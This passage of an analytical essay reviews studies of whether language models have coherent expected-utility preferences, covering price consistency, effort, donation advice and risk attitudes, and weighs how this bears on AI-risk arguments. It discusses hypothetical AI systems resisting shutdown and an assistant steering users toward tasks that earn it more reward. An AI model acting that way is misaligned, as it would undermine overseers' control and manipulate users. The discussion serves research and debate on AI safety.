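Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for sums of money instead of choices. They described a user's preferences in each prompt. In some questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In others, they gave two offers with prices and asked how much one price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

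The answers to the two kinds of question should agree. Suppose a model gives $400 and $300 as the most the user would pay for two flights, which cost $350 and $280. The first flight is then worth $50 more to the user than its price and the second $20 more, so the price of the first could rise by $30 before the user was indifferent between the two. If the model gives $80 when asked directly for that increase, no assignment of dollar values to the flights fits all its answers.

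Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and divided the questions into nine groups. For five of the models, they could reject in all nine groups the hypothesis that a single utility function fits the group's average answers. For Qwen 3.6 27B, they could reject it in four groups. The best-fitting function was typically wrong by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotel rooms.

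These errors are large, but they are compatible with the orderly rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found, because two comparisons can agree on which option is better and still differ on how much better it is. Depending on the model, the two ways of comparing offers gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of cases, but clearly favored opposite offers in at most one case in eight. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget.

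The models' inconsistent answers may also reflect bad estimates of other people's preferences, so we can't infer from them that the models' own preferences, if they have any, are inconsistent. A person with consistent tastes could still make inconsistent guesses about what a friend would pay for a hotel room. Ford and colleagues had no human participants, so it is unclear whether people would do better at the same task.

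When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for its own prices, it tended to give a lower price for selling an object than for buying it. A model that would buy a mug for $10 and sell it for $8 would lose $2 each time a trader sold it the mug and bought it back. People usually make the opposite mistake and ask for more than they would pay, which protects them from this money pump. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have made them too generous as sellers.

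### Free answers

Mazeika and colleagues also asked questions without listing the options, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 37% of the time. With many paintings to choose from, 60% is far better than chance, but the ranking from forced choices still often failed to predict a model's free answers. These results compare one kind of answer with another and don't show whether the fitted utilities affect what a model does, which *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also investigates.

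## Whether a fitted utility function predicts conduct, and what produces the choices

If a language model prefers one outcome to another, we might expect it to work harder for the first. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using the seven models whose fitted utilities had predicted their forced choices so well. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's text won. For example, a model might be asked to argue that cities should replace street parking with bike lanes, in a competition where a win would save 60 giant pandas.

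Each model did each task for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and again for one from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which text was better, without seeing the outcomes. Over 8,400 pairs, the text written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which is close enough to half to be chance. The judges did find differences when Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt:

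| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first text won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, such as research on bioweapons | No outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average. A high-ranked outcome made them less than two words longer than a low-ranked one did.

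An expected-utility maximizer could produce the first row of the table under some conditions. In three of the four groups of outcomes, even the low-ranked ones involved saving people or animals. If effort didn't lower the model's utility, the model should have done its best for both high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. But the appeal for effort shows that the models weren't doing their best. They also wrote no better for a high-ranked outcome than when nothing was at stake, even when that outcome was saving 1,000 human lives.

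### Did the models believe the offer?

A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes had changed the models' writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The change shows that the models responded to what the sponsor would fund, but not that they believed the sponsor was real. A model trained not to help with weapons may write a worse essay as soon as weapons come up, whether or not it expects anyone to build them.

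Doubt alone wouldn't explain the result, though. A model that assigns a 1% chance to the offer being real should still try harder if extra effort has no downside, because a small chance of saving lives is better than none. The models must have assigned no chance to the offer being real, or no chance to better writing helping them win, or had some reason to hold back, such as a habit of brevity from training.

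Another possibility is that the models rank outcomes without treating them as reasons to write well. A professional translator may care more about elephants than cockroaches and still do equally good work for either charity. Training may have given language models a similar policy. In that case, the fitted utilities cover only part of what guides the model's behavior, and only a small part of what guides its writing. Zhou and Ackerman had no human participants, so we don't know how much better people would write for a cause they prefer.

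According to the post, utility had a significant effect only at the very largest gaps, and that effect came entirely from political policies. Models seemed to write worse for the policies they ranked lowest, but no better for those they ranked highest.

### Advice and performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute found one kind of behavior that preferences predict well. They measured five models' preferences among 72 entities that could receive donations, then asked the models for help in separate conversations. They compared the results using rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

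| What the model had to do | Relation to its preferences |
|---|---|
| Say which of two entities a user should donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divide $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Give donation advice, with freedom to refuse | More refusals for less-preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answer yes-or-no questions to win a donation for an entity | Two models slightly more accurate for preferred entities, one slightly less, two with no clear difference |
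| Complete research and hacking tasks to win a donation | No detectable difference |

The effect on question answering was tiny. Two models did better for entities they preferred, and one of them answered 88.9% of the questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred.

The strong results at the top of the table are less surprising than they look, because "Which do you prefer?" is close to "Which should I donate to?" A model that has learned to associate one charity more strongly with good work could answer both questions from that association, without having any goal that the donation would serve. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect learned associations. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and their prompt acknowledged that the choice was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own views.

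The lack of an effect on the longer tasks is also weak evidence. Slama and colleagues used 69 such tasks, with ten entities and five attempts each, and warn that they could have missed a small effect. The models may also have had little room to improve. Before choosing the writing tasks, Zhou and Ackerman tried an appeal for effort on standard science, math and coding tests, and it didn't raise the scores. If models already do their best on problems with definite answers, even a strong preference wouldn't improve their results on them.

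*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* argues that such gaps arise partly because earlier comparisons of models' self-descriptions with their behavior relied on broad personality traits, which predict particular actions weakly even in people. But a utility function should predict actions better than a personality trait does. If it covers an outcome, it is supposed to apply to every choice that affects that outcome, whether in advice, an essay or a game.

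Effort matters less when the test is a game, because the choice is itself the behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to estimate how much weight the models give to their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then predicts the outcome of each game's last round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual outcomes, most consistently in how much money the model itself received.

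One way to avoid this gap is to start from decisions, as Samuelson did with shoppers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and the decision it would make, then look for the utilities that would make those decisions the best ones given those probabilities. These utilities at least come from the kind of choice they are meant to explain.

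The post about the writing experiment concludes that worrying preferences of the kind found in forced choices are "likely not a safety concern". That conclusion is too strong, given the results on donations. A model that gives advice to millions of people could redirect a lot of money toward its favorites without trying any harder for them.

### The sure amount a model would accept

The writing tasks and donations tested preferences among outcomes. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested how models deal with risk by measuring their certainty equivalents. The basic gamble was an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, the same gamble the two token agents faced at the start. The model chose between this gamble and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers asked about each of the eleven whole-number amounts 50 times and fitted a curve to how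 often the model took the sure tokens. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which that curve crosses 50%.

Among OpenAI's full-size models, the sure amount at which the model switches from gambling to accepting rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, but 9.49 counts as risk-neutral here because the sure amounts go up in steps of one token. A model that always gambles when offered 9 and always accepts 10 is treated as switching at 9.5.

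We could describe GPT-4.1 as maximizing expected utility with u(x) = x^0.71, and GPT-5.6 with u(x) = x. But the older models' answers depended on how the researchers asked. They were closer to risk neutral when all eleven choices appeared together, and when the prompt told the model to explain its reasoning before answering. Both conditions make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amount, and a correct calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore suggest that newer models give steadier answers because they are more likely to choose by calculating the expected value.

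They tried this on four recent models by rewording the prompt, swapping the order of the options and adding sentences such as "It is a Tuesday." The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 always moved by less than 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5's moved by 0.95 tokens when the order changed, and by 1.46 depending on whether the choices appeared together or separately. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but in its data Opus 5 varied the most on every measure.

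Rules other than expected value can also produce steady answers. When a low result would have a drastic consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models were cautious, and rewording the scenario hardly changed their answers. Their answers were much less steady when they were cautious about a result that was low but had no such consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that steadiness comes from having a single clear rule to follow, whatever the rule is.

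Mikaelson and colleagues refined their hypothesis based on the models' written explanations. They compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two other language models classify 13,538 replies in which a model had not chosen the option with the higher expected value. All but three of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and they rarely got it wrong. So the older models could do the calculation, but they let the story override it more often than the newer models did. Among replies that did follow the expected value, the share that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not reveal what caused the choices.

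### Larger stakes and richer stories

Expected value is not a general policy even for the models that follow it most closely. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles in dollars, with an even chance of winning either half or one and a half times the expected value. The certainty equivalents were roughly:

| | Even chance of $5 or $15 | Even chance of $5 million or $15 million |
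|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | $10 | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | $9.50 | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $9 | $7.6 million |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the expected value throughout. The prompt stated the expected value, so a failure to calculate it can't explain why the larger models turned down the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be copying people, who also tend to become more cautious as the stakes rise, or that safety training has made them more careful when more is at stake.

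This is evidence against maximizing expected value, but not against maximizing expected utility, because some utility functions also imply more caution at higher stakes. Every gamble had even odds, so the gambles couldn't reveal the kind of violation Allais found. Mikaelson and colleagues don't claim to have found an underlying utility function in any of the models.

Opus 5's choices also depended on what the gamble was about. In six of 13 realistic scenarios, it would accept a sure amount more than 20% below the gamble's expected value. One scenario was about how many of every 100 decisions an AI system could make without human review. Offered a certain 14 or an even chance of 80 or 10, Opus 5 calculated that the gamble averaged 45 but chose the 14. It explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake, and that human oversight catches its errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 compared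 the gamble's average of 45 with a sure amount of 34 and took the gamble.

Opus 5 may still have been consistent with expected utility, which doesn't require anyone to value independence in proportion to its amount. This is harder to say of its successor, Opus 5.5, because no utility function for independence explains why the order of the options affected its refusals. It refused the same question 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

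For some models, the certainty equivalent also depended on who would get the tokens. Kimi K3's was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person, while GPT-5.6's was 9.50 in both cases. Kimi K3's greater caution when choosing for a person could be sensible, since many people dislike risk and the prompt asked it to estimate what the person would want. In that case, its choices reflect its beliefs about people as well as its own attitude to risk.

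### A procedure applied to a problem

On gambles with stated numbers, GPT-5.6 seems to fit even the reading of expected utility as the mechanism that produces choices. In its written answers, it multiplies amounts by probabilities and picks the option with the larger total. But the problem supplies both the amounts and the probabilities. The expert system that recommended repairing an aircraft engine was also given both, and we wouldn't infer that it cared about the airline's money.

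A lasting utility function would have to compare outcomes across different problems. In the realistic scenarios, GPT-5.6 maximizes tons of grain when the question is about grain, maximizes years of life when it is about medicine, and minimizes years of construction when it is about building a subway. It takes its objective from each question, and we can't learn from its answers how much grain it would give up for a year of someone's life. The forced choices of Mazeika and colleagues do compare different kinds of outcomes, but the writing experiment casts doubt on whether such rankings guide other behavior.

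Opus 5 sometimes applied expected utility theory explicitly, but two of its replies show that this can reveal little about a lasting utility function. It had to invest a teachers' pension fund, either for a certain 5% a year over ten years or for an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. Both replies used a standard family of utility functions in which a higher coefficient means more caution. In one reply, Opus 5 chose the certain return, writing that it was better with a coefficient of about 5. In the other, it chose the gamble, writing that even with a coefficient of 10 the gamble was as good as a certain 5.9% a year.

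The two calculations use different outcomes. If utility depends on the fund's value after ten years, a coefficient of 5 makes the gamble only as good as a certain return of 3.7% a year. The 5.9% comes from applying the utility function to a single year's growth. Opus 5 therefore chose both how cautious to be and which outcomes to count while it was answering. A person consulting settled preferences would arrive at the same utility function each time.

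If a procedure produces the choices, they should change when a problem no longer looks like one the procedure fits. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found this in an experiment with 20 models. They gave the models either a gamble's stated odds or a list of 20 or 100 past results from which to estimate them. With a list, the choices of all the leading models they tested became less like those of an expected-payoff maximizer. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but large for models built mainly for conversation and for most of the openly available reasoning models. Part of this may be reasonable caution about estimating odds from a short list, and many models did better with the longer one.

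The subject matter can also affect whether a model calculates expected values. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that models were far more likely to do so in civilian scenarios than in military ones. OpenAI's o3 still calculated them often in the military scenarios, while GPT-4o rarely did in any scenario. The options had equal expected values, so the calculation couldn't have settled the choice, but a model would have had to do it to find that out.

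### Learning to choose from human writing

Ge and colleagues also studied what part of training makes a model choose by expected payoff. They compared openly available models before and after training for mathematical reasoning. The choices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conversational model, often departed from expected payoff, while those of its mathematical counterpart followed it closely when the prompt stated the odds. They saw the same general pattern in other model families.

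Ge and colleagues also examined some models at successive stages of training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had no systematic effect on these choices, so they suggest that the difference may arise earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. This is only a hypothesis, but a plausible one. Textbooks and worked solutions contain many gambles with stated odds and then calculate their expected value, and a model that learned to imitate such solutions would learn to choose by expected value in similar problems.

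If a system chooses by expected value because it has learned the method, its behavior gives little support to Omohundro's forecast that systems will become coherent by finding and repairing inconsistencies that waste their resources. A student who has learned the method will also use it in an exam, but may not use it elsewhere, such as when deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket.

Human writing also contains a lot of practical advice about risk, some of which conflicts with maximizing expected value. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly cautious only in the pension fund scenario, and Mikaelson and colleagues think one reason may be that their training data includes specific advice about prudent investing. When GPT-5.6 chose a certain 5.5% return over the gamble, it wrote that the gamble had the higher expected return but that the certain return was more prudent for teachers' retirement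 savings.

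## Model, analogy or stipulation: three readings of the borrowed theory

If language models learned how to choose from human writing, it isn't strange to describe them with expected-utility theory, which economists developed for people. Economists still find the theory useful even though people don't follow it exactly, so its failures on these networks don't alone tell us much about whether it is useful there. How we should judge it depends on whether a writer uses it as a model of the networks, as an analogy between them and people, or as a stipulation about which agents are under discussion.

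### Distortions that help a model

Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, describes idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. In what Weisberg calls Galilean idealization, scientists intend to remove the distortion when better tools or mathematics allow. Galileo, for example, wanted to study falling bodies without air resistance but had no vacuum, so he assumed that the least resistant medium he could find was close enough. In minimalist idealization, scientists leave out whatever makes no difference to the result, so nobody needs to put it back. Boyle's gas law, for example, assumes that gas molecules never collide, and at low pressure the collisions don't affect its predictions.

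Someone who models a network with expected utility could be making either a Galilean idealization or a minimalist one. A Galilean modeler treats the effects of wording and order as corrections to add later, as Tversky and Kahneman added weights for probabilities. A minimalist claims that wording and order don't matter to the behavior in question. That claim is roughly true of GPT-5.6's choices between small gambles and sure amounts of tokens, but false of Opus 5.5's choices about an AI's independence, which depended mostly on which option came first.

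Weisberg's remaining kind of idealization uses several models that contradict each other. The US National Weather Service does this because it forecasts better with three models than with one. To predict a language model's choices, we might use expected value for gambles with stated odds and ordinary human prudence for pension funds. This could predict well, but we would have no single utility function to help us work out what the language model would do in a new kind of situation.

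Whatever their aim, modelers have to say which system and choices the model covers, know where its distortions matter, and predict cases they didn't use to fit it. The last condition is essential here because, for any behavior, there is some utility function over whole histories that fits it after the fact.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, meet these conditions for the probability half of expected utility theory. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a deduction game, and social science experiments that might turn out either way. They asked 16 questions about each case, some to be answered with a probability and others with a decision, such as whether to test the patient. If a model acts on a degree of belief, a single number for each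 case should predict all 16 answers.

A single number representing a model's belief can encode any behavior if the rule that turns it into answers is flexible enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore required each decision to become steadily more likely, or steadily less likely, as that number rises. They inferred the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, it accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation.

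Smolin and Wilder also varied how they described the stakes. In one version of the prompt they told the model to act if the probability was above one-third, in another they told it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and in another they offered it a bet at two to one. An expected-utility maximizer would use the same threshold in all three. When they fitted their rule to two of these versions in two areas, it still predicted the most capable models' choices well for the remaining version in the remaining area. Weaker models did much worse. This is good evidence that capable models apply a usable probability consistently across questions, but it isn't evidence that they have lasting utilities, because the experimenters supplied the stakes in these prompts.

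### What makes an analogy relevant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes models, which are tools for prediction and explanation, from arguments by analogy, which aim only to make a conclusion plausible. It discusses three conditions that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 for a good argument by analogy. First, the familiar case and the new one must be observably alike. Second, in the familiar case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer, and we must have no compelling reason to deny a similar connection in the new case. Third, the two cases must have no known essential difference.

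Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with fluid flow. By Hesse's standard, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

The encyclopedia calls these conditions too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He suggested that metal points would attract lightning as they did the fluid, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." His guess was reasonable, though he knew of no causal connection between those properties and the attraction. The encyclopedia also objects that what counts as an essential difference depends on what we want to infer. So we can accept some analogies between people and networks and reject others.

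People's caution with pension funds gives us some reason to expect the same of a language model, because the model learned from text in which people recommend such caution. People also become more careful after losing money, but they do so because they remember the loss when they next have to choose. A loss in one conversation usually has no effect on the next copy of a language model, unless developers train on the loss or give the system a record of it. Because of this difference, we can't infer from people's behavior that a model will repair its inconsistent preferences after losing money, but the difference doesn't affect the inference about pensions.

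Omohundro and Bostrom base the risk argument on the claim that survival is useful for almost any goal, not on an analogy with human fear. The fact that computers have no evolved fear of death would be a good objection to such an analogy, but it isn't a good reason to reject their argument.

### What a stipulation can show

No experiment on a network can refute a stipulation, because a stipulation isn't a claim about networks, but we can still learn from one. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, add a fourth kind of idealization to Weisberg's three, for models that aren't meant to represent any real system. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game. Biologists were puzzled that animals of the same species often show restraint when they fight over food or mates, and many believed this restraint must have evolved for the good of the group.

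In the game, two animals compete for something worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury costs C, which is more than V. A dove retreats from a hawk and shares with another dove. The average payoff to the animal on the left is:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Hawks do well when they are rare and badly when they are common. The two strategies do equally well when the share of hawks is V/C. If V is 2 and C is 10, the population settles at 20% hawks and 80% doves. So selection among individuals could produce restraint without any benefit to the group. The game assumes an infinite population whose members reproduce asexually and meet at random, and it isn't evidence of what happened in any actual species.

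We can also use a stipulated maximizer to explain how something could happen. The paperclip maker, for example, shows how a machine without malice or fear could resist being turned off. To forecast that real systems will behave this way, we need a further argument that the systems people actually build will belong to the stipulated class.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure whether a system belongs to such a class. They compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. Their measure is how many times more likely a given policy is under the second method. In artificial worlds with ten states, a classifier could often identify which method had produced a policy. The best predictor was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimized policies tended to do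 less.

Xu and Rivera found it harder to apply the idea to language models. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B to predict either one randomly chosen piece of each text or every piece, as a rough counterpart to rare and frequent rewards. Their classifier could tell the two kinds of copy apart by the activity inside the network. The kind of training therefore leaves detectable traces, but this doesn't show that a copy trained on rare feedback has a goal.

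### Sorting the actual uses

The main uses of expected utility in writing about AI are best read as stipulations or models, not as analogies:

| Use | Best reading | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter's AIXI | Stipulation | It works as a definition of an ideal, but applies to a real machine only if the machine resembles AIXI |
| A reward function that a designer writes | Stipulation about the task | It settles what counts as success, but whether the trained network pursues the reward is a separate question |
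| Omohundro's forecast | Model of future systems | It has a target, but nobody can yet test it on the systems it describes |
| Utilities fitted to a language model | Model of its answers | They predict new forced choices and direct donation advice well, but hardly predict effort |
| "If an AI is goal-directed, it will seek power" | Stipulation | It needs evidence that real systems will be goal-directed in the required sense |

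Omohundro's forecast is the hardest to judge, because it uses a standard of rationality to predict behavior. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, point out that people use the same formal model both to describe how agents choose and to recommend how they should. Of the model's assumptions, they think only transitivity can confidently be called a requirement of rationality. Independence is disputed, and they see completeness and continuity mainly as conveniences. Continuity, for example, makes the utility function easier to handle mathematically.

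Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, makes a similar claim about logic, theories of knowledge and decision theory, that many so-called norms of rationality are there to simplify the theorist's work, like the assumption in physics that fluids can't be compressed. If this is right, an AI that tried to become more rational would have a reason to remove circular preferences, but no reason to rank every pair of outcomes just because a complete ranking makes the theory simpler. Omohundro's reasoning would then predict an agent with fewer constraints on its preferences than an expected-utility maximizer has.

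*The End of Decision Theory* goes further and argues that decision theory describes an idealized decider in order to explain real behavior. On this view, we shouldn't try to be more like ideal deciders, because much of what they do makes sense only given how they differ from us. An ideal decider never makes mistakes, so it has no reason to check its arithmetic. A system that does make mistakes will do worse if it copies this habit than if it checks.

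### When a definition becomes a forecast

A writer who switches between readings can make a weak argument look strong. Consider this version of the risk argument:

1. Any capable agent maximizes the expected utility of future outcomes.
2. With most utility functions, an agent of this kind does better if it stays on.
3. Developers will build capable agents.
4. So developers will probably build agents that try to stay on.

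A critic might object to step 1 that some impressive language models choose differently when the options are reordered. Suppose a defender replies that such models aren't capable agents in the intended sense. This reply protects step 1 by making it true by definition. But step 3 then becomes the claim that developers will build expected-utility maximizers, and evidence that they will build systems that write good software no longer supports it.

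An insurance company could define a careful driver as one who never speeds, and conclude that careful drivers never get speeding tickets. The conclusion is true, but the company can't use it to predict how many of its customers will get tickets without finding out how many of them are careful drivers.

The same goes for probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a future system will be a maximizer of the stipulated kind, and a 90% chance that such a maximizer would resist being turned off. The argument then supports an 18% chance of resistance, which is enough to worry about but much less than 90%. Any chance that other kinds of system would resist for other reasons would add to the 18%.

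"Utility" can change its meaning in the same way. Step 1 is easier to defend if utility functions can be defined over whole histories, because then every agent qualifies as a utility maximizer. Step 2 requires utility functions over something narrower, such as the number of paperclips, because an agent whose utility depends on following its present policy may have no reason to avoid being shut down.

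The defender would do better to keep the definition and look for evidence that training produces such agents, as experiments on reward-seeking aim to do, or to define a capable agent more loosely and show that the conclusion still follows. Bostrom takes the second approach when he argues that agents will tend to seek their own survival. His argument assumes that the agent plans ahead but not that it obeys all the axioms.

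### What counts as the chooser

The theory of human choice assumes a lasting chooser, fixed options and stable preferences. In a language model, the chooser could be the weights, which all copies share. It could also be a single copy in one conversation, or a character that the copy is playing.

Smolin and Wilder tested the difference between a model and its copies. They let a model reason partway through a case, then continued from that point in separate branches and measured the beliefs in each. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, so Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to one copy and not to the model as a whole. If one copy assigns a 20% chance that a patient has kidney disease and another assigns 50%, each can make sensible decisions, but an observer who pools their answers will see an inconsistent chooser, as with the couple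 who take turns shopping.

Role-playing makes this harder. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If an actor plays a reckless gambler, we can ask after the play what the actor prefers. It is less clear how to ask a language model outside a role, because every prompt might suggest one.

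A better candidate for a lasting chooser is a language agent, a program that keeps plans and memories in ordinary language and uses a language model to decide what to do next. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of philosophical accounts of belief and desire imply that such agents can have both. Their stored plans can last through many uses of the underlying model, although anyone who can edit the text can replace them.

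It can matter a great deal whether an assistant acts as a single chooser only within each task or across all of them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider an assistant whose reward depends on its current instructions. Suppose it can earn up to 10 points for summarizing a report and up to 6 for fixing a difficult bug, and the user asks it to fix the bug. An assistant that maximizes its points on the current task will fix the bug as well as it can. One that maximizes its total across tasks has a reason to persuade the user to ask for summaries instead. The two may behave identically in every test that sets a task and grades the result, so we can't use such tests to tell which kind of assistant we have.

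Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would like AI tools to have preferences that are coherent within a task but incomplete across tasks. They compare this to people, who have different goals and obligations as parents and as workers.

The options are also less settled than in a shop. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that language often forces people to state a more precise desire than they have. In his example, a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" A model that must choose between a car and a sum of money may be in a similar position. Its answer is a real choice, but the experimenter's question may have created the precise preference that the answer seems to reveal.

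One way networks suit the theory better than people do is that experimenters can ask them thousands of questions without changing the preferences they are trying to measure. A network's weights stay fixed between training runs, and a fresh copy has no fatigue or memory from earlier questions. But its answers may still change with the wording or the order of the options.

### Prediction without an analogy

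These difficulties don't rule out using the theory, because its axioms aren't specific to people. The proof that builds a utility function from preferences works for any chooser whose preferences satisfy the axioms, including a company or a program. Researchers can therefore test a network against the axioms without assuming that it resembles a person.

Dennett offers a more general defense. In what he calls the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. We start by assuming perfect rationality and "revise downward as circumstances dictate". For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight by assuming it knows that it would then lose a rook. Dennett also applies the method to clams, thermostats and even lightning.

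Dennett holds that any system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really has beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It treats the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature, and warns against taking a language model's seemingly intentional behavior as evidence of real intentions. We can use the stance for prediction without settling this disagreement.

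The alternatives have their own problems. We could try to predict a network from what it is made of, as physicists do with other things, but a person can't work through billions of weights by hand. We predict an alarm clock from its design, but the designers of a trained network don't write the rules it follows. A more realistic theory of human psychology might not be more literal either. Moscati argues that people can't carry out the processes in behavioral and heuristic models, even unconsciously, because these are also too demanding, so we should give those models an as-if reading too.

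Still, a description that has worked so far may stop working in new conditions. Dennett's example is an alarm clock full of liquid helium, whose behavior we can no longer predict from its design. The intentional stance might fail in a similar way for a future AI far more capable than any yet tested.

To use the intentional stance, we also have to decide what the system wants. For people, Dennett begins with a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. We have no such list for trained networks. If we add survival because people want to survive, we are reasoning by analogy again and assuming part of what the risk argument was supposed to show.

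### Does the theory fit because developers trained for it?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI researchers rely too much on expected utility. They build on Thornley's reply to money-pump arguments to argue that an agent can be rational without maximizing expected utility, a question Thornley leaves open. Like Bales, they think we can infer little about an AI's goals just from describing it as an expected-utility maximizer. They add that for many utility functions, no efficient calculation can produce choices that obey the axioms. Suppose a planner can approve any combination of 50 projects, and the value of each depends on which others go ahead. A planner that can't compare all of the roughly 10¹⁵ combinations needs shortcuts, which may lead to inconsistent choices.

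Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest instead predicting AI systems from how training works, what succeeds in economic competition, or what is possible with limited computing power. This is good advice for forecasting, but a designer can still use a utility function within a narrow task, where they agree that people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other.

A different objection is that the theory fits language models because developers built it into them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 87% used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly, and that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Mazeika and colleagues had found that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues ask whether this should surprise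 us if developers train models according to the axioms of rational choice theory.

In one common method of training language models, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network learns to give each reply a score that matches those comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce replies with higher scores. These scores can't rank replies in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. So if a model trained this way has orderly preferences, we can't conclude that intelligence alone produces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a related danger, that researchers who rely on a misleading analogy may "construct… data that conform to it".

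But this training doesn't guarantee the result Mazeika and colleagues found. The scores rank replies to a prompt, while the experiment compared outcomes such as an asteroid impact and receiving a kayak. A grader that looks at one conversation at a time could give full marks to a model that prefers A to B in one conversation, B to C in another and C to A in a third. The scores also don't require models to satisfy the independence axiom. And training with scores hasn't made models consistent in everything, as their conflicting prices for hotel rooms show.

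Even if Smart and colleagues are right about the cause, the fitted utilities may still predict a model's answers. A clock tells the time because someone built it to, and that makes it more trustworthy. The objection instead casts doubt on the inference from today's models to systems that developers train in other ways.

Researchers could test it by asking a model the same questions before and after this kind of training. If the orderly ranking appears only afterward, the training probably produced it. If the ranking is there from the start, the model more likely learned it from human writing, since people mostly agree on easy comparisons between outcomes.

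## What changes in arguments about AI risk if systems are far from coherent

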